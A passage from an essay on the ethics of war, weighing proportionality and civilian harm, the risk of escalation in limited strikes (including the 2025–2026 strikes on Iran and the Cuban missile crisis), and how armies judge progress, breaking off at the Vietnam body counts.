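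The law applies equally to both sides, whichever is in the right, for a practical reason. Nearly every army believes its cause is just, so a rule that depended on the cause would give each side an excuse to disregard the other side's civilians. But complying with the law does not by itself show that an attack is morally justified.

### Two ways to hit a depot

Suppose a country is defending itself against an invasion, and shells from an enemy depot will kill 15 people on its side unless it destroys the depot. The country's commander has to identify the advantage of destroying it, forecast the civilian harm, look for a less harmful way to do it, compare the results and decide.

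Here, the advantage is 15 lives. Some attacks fail at this step because the advantage is too small. In 1998, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa, President Clinton considered firing cruise missiles at a tannery that Osama bin Laden owned. According to the 9/11 Commission, which Chapa cites, Clinton decided against hitting the tannery because the strike would have killed bystanders and hardly hurt bin Laden. He didn't need a precise forecast of the deaths to decide this.

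The commander's staff then forecast the harm. A strike by day has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the depot. It will probably kill 6 civilians, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a street market next door will be open, in which case it will kill 60. A strike by night will kill 2 civilians, but it has only an 80 per cent chance of success because the crews are more likely to miss.

| | Day strike | Night strike |
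|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 | 0.80 × 15 = 12 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4 | 2 |
| Expected deaths, counted double | 22.8 | 4 |

The day strike saves more people than it kills, so it passes a bare count of lives. But it fails the test of necessity, because it saves only about two more people than the night strike and kills about nine more civilians. Article 57 leads to the same answer, because a commander can change the time of an attack to reduce the harm.

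Applying necessity requires some judgement, because the night strike achieves slightly less. A commander who required alternatives to be exactly as effective could reject almost all of them.

The bare count also treats killing someone as no worse than failing to save someone. Most people disagree. If each death caused counts as much as two deaths prevented, the day strike is disproportionate even when no night strike is possible, while the night strike is still proportionate. Nobody can show that two is the right multiplier, but the exact number hardly matters in this case. The day strike fails at any multiplier above 1.25 and the night strike passes at any multiplier up to six, so an officer who used two and an officer who used five would reach the same verdict on both strikes.

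### When the forecast is uncertain

Patrick Tomlin, whom Chapa quotes, complains that philosophers often assume a person defending herself knows exactly what each option will do. He says few people who face a violent attack know this much, so how they should judge proportionality without that knowledge is an important moral and practical question.

In the example, it would be wrong to choose the attack that is most likely to turn out proportionate. The day strike has an 85.5 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.9) of destroying the depot and killing only 6 people, which would be proportionate even if those deaths counted double. The night strike has only an 80 per cent chance of turning out so well. A commander who looked only at these odds would choose the day strike, although on average it kills more than five times as many civilians.

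Expected harm is a better measure because it includes the market, but it depends on an accurate forecast. If the chance that the market is open were 16 per cent instead of 10, the day strike would fail even the bare count. An officer who guessed "about one in ten" may not be able to rule out one in six, so sending a drone to look at the street could matter more than any further argument about how to weigh the deaths.

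Chapa argues that armed forces have a moral duty to improve such predictions. A commander misled by her evidence may be blameless, but commanders who intend to follow the rule will usually kill fewer people if they have better evidence.

More accurate weapons have helped. In the Second World War, American bombers typically put half their bombs within about 1,200 feet of the target. By the Vietnam War, laser-guided bombs had reduced that distance to 25 feet. Maja Zehfuss, whom Chapa quotes, points out that the other half land further away. Even with accurate weapons, a commander may not know who is at the target. The missiles that Clinton did fire in 1998 hit the intended sites, but bin Laden was in another city, and people still dispute whether the Sudanese factory that the missiles destroyed was making chemical weapons.

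### Comparing things with no common unit

The depot is an unusually easy case because both sides of the comparison are numbers of lives. Commanders more often attack a bridge, a radar or a headquarters, and there is no obvious way to say how many civilian lives a radar is worth. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that one would have to multiply the military value by some coefficient to get the number of permitted deaths, and that nobody can say what the coefficient is.

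The philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez make a more radical objection in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argue that basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for ranking the options that offer them. If one option contained all the good of another and more, nobody would have a reason to choose the other. When people face a real choice, each option offers something the other lacks, so the instruction to choose the greater good overall gives them no guidance.

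On their account, fairness limits how much unintended harm a commander may accept, and the Golden Rule is the test of fairness. She should ask whether she would accept the same deaths for the same gain if the civilians were her own people.

Their objection counts against the view that proportionality is a calculation with a single right answer. It is less convincing against rough comparisons, which people make all the time without a unit of measurement. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killing, quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE, Israel's Supreme Court admitted that the balance is difficult and approached it through examples. The court said soldiers may shoot at a sniper on his porch even if a neighbour is hit, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents. Most people can agree with both judgements without a numerical formula.

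Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, tries to use harm as the common unit. In a passage that Chapa quotes, he says that attacking forces must predict both the harm their attack will prevent in current or future operations and the harm it will do to civilians. On this view, destroying a bridge is valuable only because it stops enemy tanks from crossing and killing people. Haque concedes that such predictions may seem impractical, but says they are "ubiquitous in warfare" and that making them is a basic skill of responsible command.

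This is useful because a staff officer who has to say whom an attack will protect, and from what, can't settle for a phrase like "degrading the enemy's capability". It works best for targets like the depot, where the link to later deaths is direct. Destroying a headquarters might save thousands of people by ending the war early, or save nobody because a deputy takes over within the hour. Haque's reply also leaves out political independence, as any count of deaths does. Retaking a town has some value even when it saves nobody, so the commander again has to compare two different kinds of good.

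### How experts judged the same attacks

If the rule gives usable guidance, people who know it well should give similar answers about the same attack. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the European Journal of International Law, tested this in an experiment. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a report in Hebrew, gives the design and figures in detail.

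The researchers recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two attacks, in random order. In both, a country was defending itself against an unjust invasion two weeks into the war. One target was the enemy's main headquarters, with considerable strategic value, and the other was a fairly small airbase, one of three, with only tactical value. Both stood near a densely populated area, and the chance to attack would probably be gone by the next day. The researchers told participants that no less harmful option existed, to keep them from confusing proportionality with necessity.

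Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who thought it was could then say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible up to a number of deaths they specified, that it was permissible almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or that they had no reasoned answer. To test for bias, the researchers told some participants that the attack would kill about 30 civilians. They also described the attack to some participants as a future event and to others as a past one.

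Academics and officers seemed to understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public, whose answers were spread fairly evenly over the three options. They also tended to permit more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the principle requires, while the public did not do so reliably. But the numbers they gave varied widely.

| Group | Headquarters: median answer | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median answer | Airbase: middle half of answers |
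|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The middle half excludes the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, some of which were enormous. The officers' median answer for the headquarters was 50, but their mean was 11,448. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) also reports disagreement near the centre, with the academics' answers for the headquarters differing by 100 deaths between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

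Specialism and combat experience explained little of this, but nationality mattered. Americans permitted more deaths than other participants and agreed less with each other. For the headquarters, the middle half of the answers spanned more than 900 deaths among both American academics and American officers, but no more than 115 among academics from other countries and Israeli officers. As a rough test of agreement, Statman and colleagues asked whether this span was smaller than the group's median answer. In every group it was larger. The non-American academics came closest, with a span 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times.

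The evidence on bias is weaker. Statman and colleagues say that irrelevant details influenced academics and the public but not officers. But in their statistical appendix, even the clearest of these effects, such as the influence on academics of the order of the two attacks, are significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that officers are less biased than scholars.

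### How much the experiment shows

The answers vary too much to support a claim that the rule fixes a number. But people who name very different maximums can still agree about a particular attack. If the staff expected the strike on the headquarters to kill 30 civilians, about three quarters of the officers who gave a number, and more than three quarters of the academics, would have allowed it, because they set their limit at 30 or higher. At 100 expected deaths, the same respondents would have split. Commanders usually have to accept or reject a single forecast, and people may agree on that decision more than the table suggests.

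Most of the academics are missing from the table because only 82 of the 289 gave a number for either attack, compared with 123 of the 234 officers. Some of the others may have thought that no specific number could be right, a reasonable view of the principle. Those who did answer also worked alone on a questionnaire, without the intelligence, lawyers or colleagues a commander would normally consult.

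Participants also read that nobody could predict how far either attack would help to win the war or save lives on the defenders' side, so they had to guess what the headquarters was worth before deciding how many deaths it justified. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli legal scholar who responds to the study in the same Hebrew report, thinks different estimates of the military advantage explain part of the disagreement. He suggests that the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians also contribute. Telling all participants that the attack would save 15 lives would help to separate these explanations.

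Better information probably wouldn't remove the disagreement entirely. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, says that reasonable commanders often weigh military advantage against civilian harm differently even when the facts are fairly clear, and that the law was deliberately designed for flexibility rather than consistency. Political views also affect judgements of proportionality. In an earlier experiment that the Israel Democracy Institute summarises, legal experts judged whether a plan that limited individual rights was proportionate. About 91 per cent of the hawks approved it, but only 52 per cent of the doves did, though both groups adjusted their answers to the facts of the case.

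### Living with the disagreement

Amichai Cohen, another Israeli lawyer who responds to the study, thinks that people who search for a number misunderstand the law. He says the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. A commander must gather the information a reasonable commander would, plan to reduce the harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. According to Cohen, the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks all involved a failure to take precautions, and no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

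Cohen's duties are easier to check than a balance of values, and they probably save more lives, but they can't replace weighing the military gain against the civilian harm. A commander might gather every report, warn every household, choose the least harmful weapon and still expect to kill 500 people to destroy one radar. The attack would be wrong even though she had been careful.

Kremnitzer tries to make the comparison less vague. He recommends describing the advantage in concrete terms and expressing it as lives saved wherever possible, much as Haque does. He also suggests imagining the attack in reverse and asking how many of our own civilians we think an enemy could justifiably kill for a similar advantage. This is close to the test of fairness in Finnis, Boyle and Grisez. Reversing the attack won't produce a number either, but it helps counter the habit of giving foreign civilians less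 weight, which is one of the most likely errors in such a judgement.

Kremnitzer also wants commanders to examine the purpose, the chance of success and the alternatives before they weigh an attack against civilian harm, so that fewer cases depend on that weighing. In an experiment reported by the Israel Democracy Institute, people protected rights more when the test they applied focused on necessity than when it focused on balancing. This gives his view some support, although the experiment was not about military attacks.

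Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the rule. They think experts can reliably recognise clearly excessive harm, and suggest that the drafters of the treaty may have had only such cases in mind. They conclude that courts will seldom be justified in convicting a soldier of breaking the rule. In doubtful cases, they suggest, a state might hold back unless its survival is at stake, in which case it might follow its best judgement. Their approach seems sensible for criminal trials, but it leaves a wide middle range in which almost any decision is defensible. It also gives governments a reason to describe every war as a fight for survival.

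De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) say in a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They propose understanding the proportionality requirement through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person rather than from rules or outcomes, an approach Aquinas would have recognised. But of two officers of excellent character, one might still name 30 deaths and the other 200. An account of virtue can explain why an officer should seek advice, face an unwelcome forecast and be willing to cancel the attack, but it doesn't determine which number is right.

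### How much risk soldiers should accept

Attacks that do less harm to civilians are often more dangerous for the people who carry them out. In the traditional doctrine of double effect, a soldier may cause civilian deaths that he foresees but doesn't intend, if they are proportionate. Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the soldier must also try to reduce the harm to civilians, and accept some risk to himself in doing so. One of Walzer's examples is the Free French pilots who bombed German targets in occupied France. They flew low to hit the targets more accurately, although this made them easier to shoot down.

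In the depot example, suppose a small team could clear the nearby houses before the night strike. This would save the 2 civilians but carry a 40 per cent chance that one soldier would die. On Walzer's view, the commander should normally send the team. Walzer thinks soldiers should accept risk up to the point where any more would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Article 57 requires "feasible" precautions but doesn't set a level of risk above which a precaution stops being feasible.

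The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin took the opposite view in 2005, arguing that a state owes more to its own soldiers, who are citizens in uniform, than to foreign civilians outside its control. Many armies seem to act on something like this principle, though that doesn't show that they are right. The Israeli policy institute JCFA cites Somalia, Kosovo and Iraq as evidence that Western armies will risk many civilian lives to protect their own troops.

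A commander has special duties to her soldiers, many of whom did not choose to be there. But the civilians beside the depot did not choose the attack either, and they gain nothing from it. Even if a soldier's life counted for twice as much as a foreign civilian's, a 40 per cent chance of losing one soldier would be less bad than two certain civilian deaths. Walzer's demand becomes harder to defend as the danger to the soldiers approaches the danger to the civilians.

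### When a decisive victory seems worth more

Robert Kaufman, a professor of public policy at Pepperdine University, thinks these restraints can make wars worse. In a 2017 article in Providence, an American journal of Christianity and foreign policy, he uses Aquinas's account of prudence to argue that decisiveness should take priority over proportionality when the two conflict. Just wars aim at a rightly ordered peace, and he thinks peace usually lasts longest when one side has clearly lost and its regime is gone.

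Kaufman's main example is the end of the First World War. The Allies accepted an armistice while the German army was still retreating in good order, so many Germans never believed they had lost, and Hitler exploited the myth that politicians had betrayed the army. In the next war, Roosevelt and Churchill insisted on unconditional surrender. Kaufman also thinks the coalition stopped bombing Iraq's retreating Republican Guard too soon in 1991, which helped Saddam Hussein survive and led to another war. He rejects Walzer's demand as a categorical rule, and defends the American bombing of Germany and Japan, including the two atomic bombs, arguing that it shortened the war and saved more people than it killed.

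Kaufman does set some limits. He accepts that nuclear weapons ruled out total victory over the Soviet Union, and that a limited war in Korea was wiser than an all-out one. He also says that decent leaders should always ask whether less severe means would achieve the same result.

Part of his argument is an appeal to proportionality. Defenders who claim that bombing saves more lives than it takes don't need to argue that decisiveness overrides the comparison between lives saved and lives lost. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge each attack separately or the campaign as a whole. The wider view has some merit, since stopping early can lead to more fighting and more civilian deaths. Haque allows for this when he counts harm prevented in later operations.

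However, Kaufman's benefits are much harder to predict than Haque's. If a commander may count a durable peace in ten years' time in favour of today's strike, the benefit is so large and so uncertain that it could justify almost any number of deaths. The words "concrete and direct" are meant to exclude such claims. A commander who looks that far ahead would also have to count harmful effects that Kaufman mostly leaves out. Kremnitzer mentions that an attack can create hatred and a desire for revenge, which may prolong the war it was supposed to end.

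His defence of strategic bombing has a more basic problem. He accepts that the British campaign treated civilians and combatants alike. To the extent that it did so deliberately, it broke the ban on attacking civilians. In the tradition he claims to defend, that ban holds even if an attack saves more lives than it takes, and Aquinas does not allow prudence to override it either.

Kaufman's example of Fallujah shows how hard it is to test his claim. American forces attacked the Iraqi city in April 2004 and halted after a few days because of heavy civilian casualties, according to JCFA. They attacked again in November, and reported deaths range from a few hundred to several thousand. Kaufman thinks the restraint in April increased the eventual harm, and it may have. But the far more destructive battle in November didn't bring a lasting peace either, and Islamic State fighters took the city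 in January 2014. Kaufman could blame the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011, as he does for the country's later collapse. If he is right, the peace depended on a decision another president made seven years later, and nobody who approved an attack in 2004 could have counted on it.

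## Judging the risk of escalation

An attack can also cause deaths far from its target if the enemy responds and the fighting grows. In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz explained that if one side uses force without restraint, the other has to match it or lose, so each pushes the other further. He called this reciprocal action and wrote that there is "no logical limit" to an act of force (translation quoted in Renic, 2026, *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*).

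Clausewitz argued that, in theory, war escalates to the extreme. He thought real wars usually stop short of this because they don't consist of a single blow, each side knows something about the other, and the political aim is often not worth an all-out effort. His argument gives a government reason to fear escalation but no way to estimate how likely it is.

### Why escalation is hard to forecast

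Escalation is harder to forecast than the direct harm of a bomb. Staff know roughly how far the blast will reach and how many people live nearby, but escalation depends on how an adversary reacts to what he thinks the attack means. He may mistake a single strike for the start of an invasion. He also has a reason to seem readier for war than he is, since that may deter the attack. Even if his intentions are clear, a rival at home may force him to escalate, or an officer may fire without orders.

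The worst outcomes are also rare and very harmful, which makes experience a poor guide. Suppose a president orders ten strikes over several years, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. There is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them will. If no war starts, the president may conclude that the advisers exaggerated the danger. Knowing what usually happens, which Aquinas thought was enough for most human purposes, is not enough here because most of the expected harm comes from rare outcomes.

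### Force short of war

In a preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer distinguished "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones and isolated missile strikes, from invasions and large bombing campaigns. He called the ethics of such measures *jus ad vim*, the just use of limited force. Brunstetter and Braun, in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), developed this idea into a set of principles. They allow more causes for limited force than for war, including attacks on embassies and the kidnapping of citizens, but they add restrictions, chiefly a new condition, the probability of escalation. Under this condition, a government must justify a limited strike by the stricter standards for war if the strike is very likely to lead to war, and it must keep reassessing the risk as circumstances change.

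Daniel Brunstetter later made this the centre of a book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021). Its guiding maxim is a presumption against escalation, a moral commitment not to let limited force turn into war. Brunstetter says a government should make a "Rubicon assessment" before using force, which the review essay *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022) describes as deciding what level of force, if any, is justified. He doesn't want leaders to treat a strike as something to try before going to war. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*, he treats escalation as crossing a line into war, not as a gradual increase in force.

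The presumption usefully makes a government think beyond the first strike. But a condition that applies only when war is highly probable is too weak, because even a 5 per cent chance of war may be far too much to risk for a small gain. The government has to consider how bad the war would be as well as how likely it is.

The philosopher Helen Frowe has pointed out that ordinary proportionality already requires this. She argues in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) that the new principles are redundant and depend on an implausible reading of the old ones. In a reply printed with Brunstetter's rejoinder, *Jus ad Vim* (2016), she adds that theorists of every school can count the harms of escalation when they judge proportionality. Brunstetter answers that the moral rules are unclear in a grey area between law enforcement and war. Frowe seems right that proportionality can take escalation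 into account, but a presumption can still be useful because it settles who has to make the case when nobody can weigh the harms reliably.

A more serious objection is that a separate ethics of limited force makes violence easier to permit. Coady, whom Brunstetter and Braun quote, says we do not need a more permissive theory, because any resort to political violence should meet the same test of genuine reluctance. The historian Samuel Moyn worries that limited force, because it seems humane, is "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space". He argues that the Obama administration's strict rules for protecting civilians in drone strikes helped quieten criticism of the wider war.

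Some evidence supports this worry. Brunstetter and Braun report a sixfold increase in drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama, and say that killing suspected terrorists risked becoming the default tactic instead of a last resort. But the increase came before they published their principles, so it shows that cheap and precise weapons encourage the use of force, not that the theory does. Brunstetter developed his framework partly to restrain what he saw as the Obama administration's abuses. Renic, who doubts that AI could calculate the odds of escalation reliably, sympathises with the objection but would keep the presumption. Christian Braun takes a similar middle position in *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023). He accepts that limited force differs morally from full-scale war but sees no need for an independent framework.

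Limited strikes can also lead to escalation because they require so little of the attacker. An adversary may conclude that a government willing to fire only a few missiles will not do more, and ignore the warning. The government then has to strike again, harder, to make its threats believable. Retaliation carries a similar danger. Reed (2024) uses Aquinas in *On Limited Force* to argue that prudent justice requires more than restoring a balance through retribution. A retaliatory strike may seem fair to the side that launches it and still provoke another.

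### A strike that might start a war

Suppose a limited strike on a militia's rocket store would save 200 lives on average, after subtracting the people it would kill directly. The militia's sponsor is a well-armed state, and open war with that state would kill 50,000 people. The strike is worth its risk only if it raises the chance of war by less than 200 ÷ 50,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

The government's advisers disagree about how much the strike would raise the chance of war.

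| Increase in the chance of war | Expected deaths from war | Lives saved minus expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 50 | 150 |
| 0.4 percentage points | 200 | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 500 | −300 |
| 5 percentage points | 2,500 | −2,300 |

The most optimistic adviser thinks the strike prevents four times as many deaths as it causes, while the most pessimistic thinks it causes more than twelve times as many as it prevents. The advisers may all agree about the rockets, the militia and the moral value of a life.

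The figures in the first column are increases because war might break out even without a strike. If the chance is 2 per cent with no strike and 2.3 per cent with one, the strike passes. A strike might also lower the chance of war by deterring the sponsor. An adviser who reports only that "there is a 2 per cent risk of war if we strike" has left out the risk without a strike, which the government also needs to know.

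No available record can settle which adviser is right. Brunstetter and Braun cite a count by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, of thirty-six limited US military operations after the Cold War. Even if none of the thirty-six had led to war, a true risk of 8 per cent per operation would still be statistically plausible, and that is higher than the most pessimistic estimate here. Showing with reasonable confidence that the risk was below 0.4 per cent would take about 750 comparable strikes without a war. The thirty-six aren't closely comparable, because a raid on a militia in a collapsed state is weak evidence about the risk of a strike on the ally of a nuclear power. War games and simulated crises with language models can supply more cases, but the players don't face the consequences that real leaders do.

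### Acting without a reliable estimate

One response is to act on the best estimate available. Governments have to do this in most decisions, and refusing to name a figure doesn't remove the risk. But, as with the strike on the depot, the best estimate is an average, not the most likely figure. Suppose a minister thinks the true increase is either 0.1 or 5 percentage points, and is 90 per cent confident in the lower figure. Her average is 0.59 points, and the strike fails the test. For it to pass, she would have to be about 94 per cent confident in the lower figure.

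A government could instead refuse to act whenever the worst case is catastrophic. This rule needs no probabilities, and it protects against the overconfidence that makes leaders pick the low figure. It is most convincing when a country could never recover from the worst outcome. As a general rule it forbids too much, since almost any use of force against a well-armed state could conceivably end in catastrophe. Doing nothing could also end in catastrophe, if the militia's next rocket hits a crowded stadium and the public demands war. An adversary who knew a government followed the rule could also get his way by threatening a war he didn't want.

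A government may also be able to choose steps it can reverse. Suppose it could intercept the militia's supply ships instead. That would save only 120 lives, but the advisers think it would raise the chance of war by between 0.02 and 0.2 percentage points. The expected loss is between 10 and 100 lives, so the interception is worthwhile on every adviser's estimate. The government can act before the advisers settle their disagreement, and the sponsor's reaction may help them settle it.

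Reversible steps are usually the best response when they are available, but some are harder to reverse than they look. A government can order its ships home, but if it has publicly promised to stop the supplies, its leaders may find retreat humiliating and escalate instead. Delay also gives the militia time to hide the rockets, and a nervous crew can open fire during an interception.

### The bishops on limited nuclear war

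The National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States considered the most extreme form of the problem in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter on war and nuclear weapons. The bishops adopted it by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. NATO's plans at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet invasion was overwhelming its conventional forces. Some strategists thought the two sides could then keep the exchange limited.

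The bishops doubted that a nuclear exchange would stay limited. They asked whether leaders with little time and fragmentary information could make the precise decisions this would require, and whether commanders could still choose targets carefully amid the destruction. They put the burden of proof on those who claimed that limits would hold, and opposed starting a nuclear war on any scale. Their position comes close to a rule of refusing when the worst case is catastrophic, and nuclear war is the case that best suits such a rule. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear exchange, so no one had a record from which to estimate the odds of escalation.

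The bishops claimed only limited authority for this conclusion. Their letter treats principles such as the immunity of noncombatants as binding on everyone. Paragraph 10 of *The Challenge of Peace* explains that applying these principles to particular cases involves prudential judgements, based on circumstances that can change or that people of good will can interpret differently, and gives the letter's treatment of "no first use" as an example. Such judgements are "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should give them serious attention.

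A Catholic officer who thought a nuclear exchange could be contained would be disputing the bishops' forecast, while one who proposed bombing a city to kill its inhabitants would be rejecting a principle, no matter how well he could predict the Soviet response. This distinction is harder to draw in practice. Christianity Today describes the bishops as holding that nuclear conflict makes indiscriminate killing inevitable. If that is true, there is little room to dispute the forecast. If such killing is only very likely, the case against first use depends on how one weighs the risk.

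The distinction doesn't excuse a careless forecast, though. The bishops' tolerance would not extend to an officer who had never asked how his headquarters would communicate after the first explosions.

### Blockade or air strike in October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike on the missile sites. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, so some might survive and be fired. A strike would also kill Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might feel obliged to respond, perhaps against West Berlin.

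Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. It stopped further deliveries of weapons without killing anyone at the outset, and Khrushchev could comply simply by ordering ships to turn round. Kennedy could still order the air strike later, whereas he could not have undone a strike and tried a blockade. The main drawback was the time it took, because the blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba and Soviet crews kept working on them.

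American intelligence estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. There were in fact more than 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about at the time. An adviser who thought an air strike and invasion carried a small risk of nuclear war might have reasoned carefully from the intelligence and still been badly wrong. The decision to blockade depended less on the quality of that intelligence.

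The blockade was not safe, however. On 27 October American destroyers enforcing it dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain considered firing the torpedo. The same day a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to retaliate if a plane was shot down, but he held back. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

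The crisis ended without war, but that doesn't prove Kennedy chose well. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy himself put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If he was right, even the blockade was a huge risk, defensible only because the alternatives seemed worse. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, later put the result down to "plain dumb luck". A stronger argument for the blockade, which Kennedy could have made on the day he chose it, is that he did not know how Khrushchev would react, and a blockade gave each man a chance to find out what the other would do before Americans and Russians were killing each other.

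### From the 2025 strikes to the 2026 war with Iran

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran* describes Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, which hit military leaders, air defences, missile sites, nuclear scientists and enrichment plants. On 22 June the United States joined with Operation Midnight Hammer, a single night of strikes on three nuclear sites. In response, Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

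That week, the American strikes looked like a limited use of force that had not escalated. But on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and this time their targets included Iran's political leaders. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) also lists military leaders and the ballistic missile and nuclear programmes as targets.

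The overlap in targets is the best evidence that the strikes helped to cause the war. The second campaign targeted the same nuclear programme that the first was supposed to have dealt with, so Washington evidently did not think the first had settled the dispute. The 2025 strikes also ended a long period in which the United States had avoided openly attacking Iranian territory, and a second attack is usually easier to order than a first. Iran's restrained reply may plausibly have persuaded officials that the consequences of a larger attack would be tolerable too, but this is a guess about their thinking.

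One argument against a causal link is that the war began eight months later, after a ceasefire and negotiations, rather than growing directly out of an exchange of attacks. Appleton, in *Tehran at High Noon*, a critical commentary, describes the 2026 attack as deliberate and planned for weeks. The two governments launched it while an Omani mediator believed a deal was within reach. Appleton also counts it as the third major American use of force in eight weeks, after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. On that view, a general change in Washington's readiness to use force might explain the war better than anything that happened in June.

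The hostility also predated both attacks. Lovitky (2025), in *Beyond Jus ad Bellum*, argues that the rules on resorting to force in peacetime did not apply to Israel's attack in June 2025. If Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, the strikes and the later war may both have resulted from it. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which defends the American action, likewise traces the June strikes to years of Iranian attacks and threats.

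The evidence fits the view that the strikes made the war easier to start, but it doesn't show that there would have been no war without them. Iran might have made an agreement if nobody had bombed it, or Israel and the United States might have gone to war sooner. The outcome also can't show which forecast was right in June 2025, since a war eight months later is compatible with an honest estimate of either 5 or 50 per cent.

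In 2013, Brunstetter and Braun suggested that if Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons, and limited force had a good chance of stopping it, a government should try limited force even if failure would mean war. The June strikes probably did not meet the first condition, because American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Brunstetter and Braun also asked what it would take to make sure the threat did not return, but left the question open. A government facing a decision like the one in June 2025 needs to answer that question before the first strike, because a threat that returns creates pressure to strike again.

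People also disagree about whether the 2026 campaign counted as escalation. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called it an escalation on the day it began, in a statement that Warner-Hudson quotes in the Fordham International Law Journal. *Just War Theory and Epic Fury*, in First Things, describes restricted aims and no sign of a ground invasion. Advisers who differ this much about what counts as escalation could give very different odds of it even if they agreed about what Iran would do.

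People estimating the risk of escalation also have to agree on the period the estimate covers. An American adviser who said in June 2025 that Iran was unlikely to answer with open war would have been right. To estimate the chance that the United States would be at war with Iran by the following spring, she would also have had to predict what her own government would do.

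## Judging progress and deciding when to stop

A government at war has to keep asking whether to continue, because the forecasts it relied on at the start soon go out of date. It has to judge whether the fighting is bringing its aim closer, and whether what it can still gain is worth the deaths that continuing would cause. Thousands of people may already have died, and philosophers disagree about whether those deaths should affect the decision.

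### Choosing what to count

In a war with a front line, a military staff can follow its progress on a map. Guerrilla wars often have no front, so the staff needs an indicator, something it can count that should rise or fall as it nears its aim. The political scientist Scott Gartner argues in *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997) that military organisations rely on a few such "dominant indicators" and tend to reconsider their strategy when one of them changes unusually fast. If he is right, a badly chosen indicator can keep a failing strategy going for years, because it doesn't show the sudden change that would lead the organisation to reconsider.

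A useful indicator must differ between a war that an army is winning and one that it is losing. Suppose a staff thinks the two are equally likely. It expects enemy deaths to rise in 80 per cent of months if the army is winning and in 70 per cent if it is losing, since an enemy who sends more men to fight will also lose more. A month of rising enemy deaths should then increase the staff's confidence that the army is winning from 50 to only about 53 per cent. If the staff expects attacks started by the enemy to fall in 70 per cent of months when the army is winning but in only 20 per cent when it is losing, a month with fewer such attacks should increase its confidence from 50 to about 78 per cent.

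### Body counts in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, hoped to reach what he called the "crossover point", when his forces would kill communist soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after each fight, measured only the losses. The Americans had much weaker evidence about the replacements. About 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam every year.

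In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that his forces had reached the crossover point everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. His claim depended on an estimate of enemy numbers, and CIA analysts thought his headquarters was leaving out large numbers of part-time militia. The following January the communists attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

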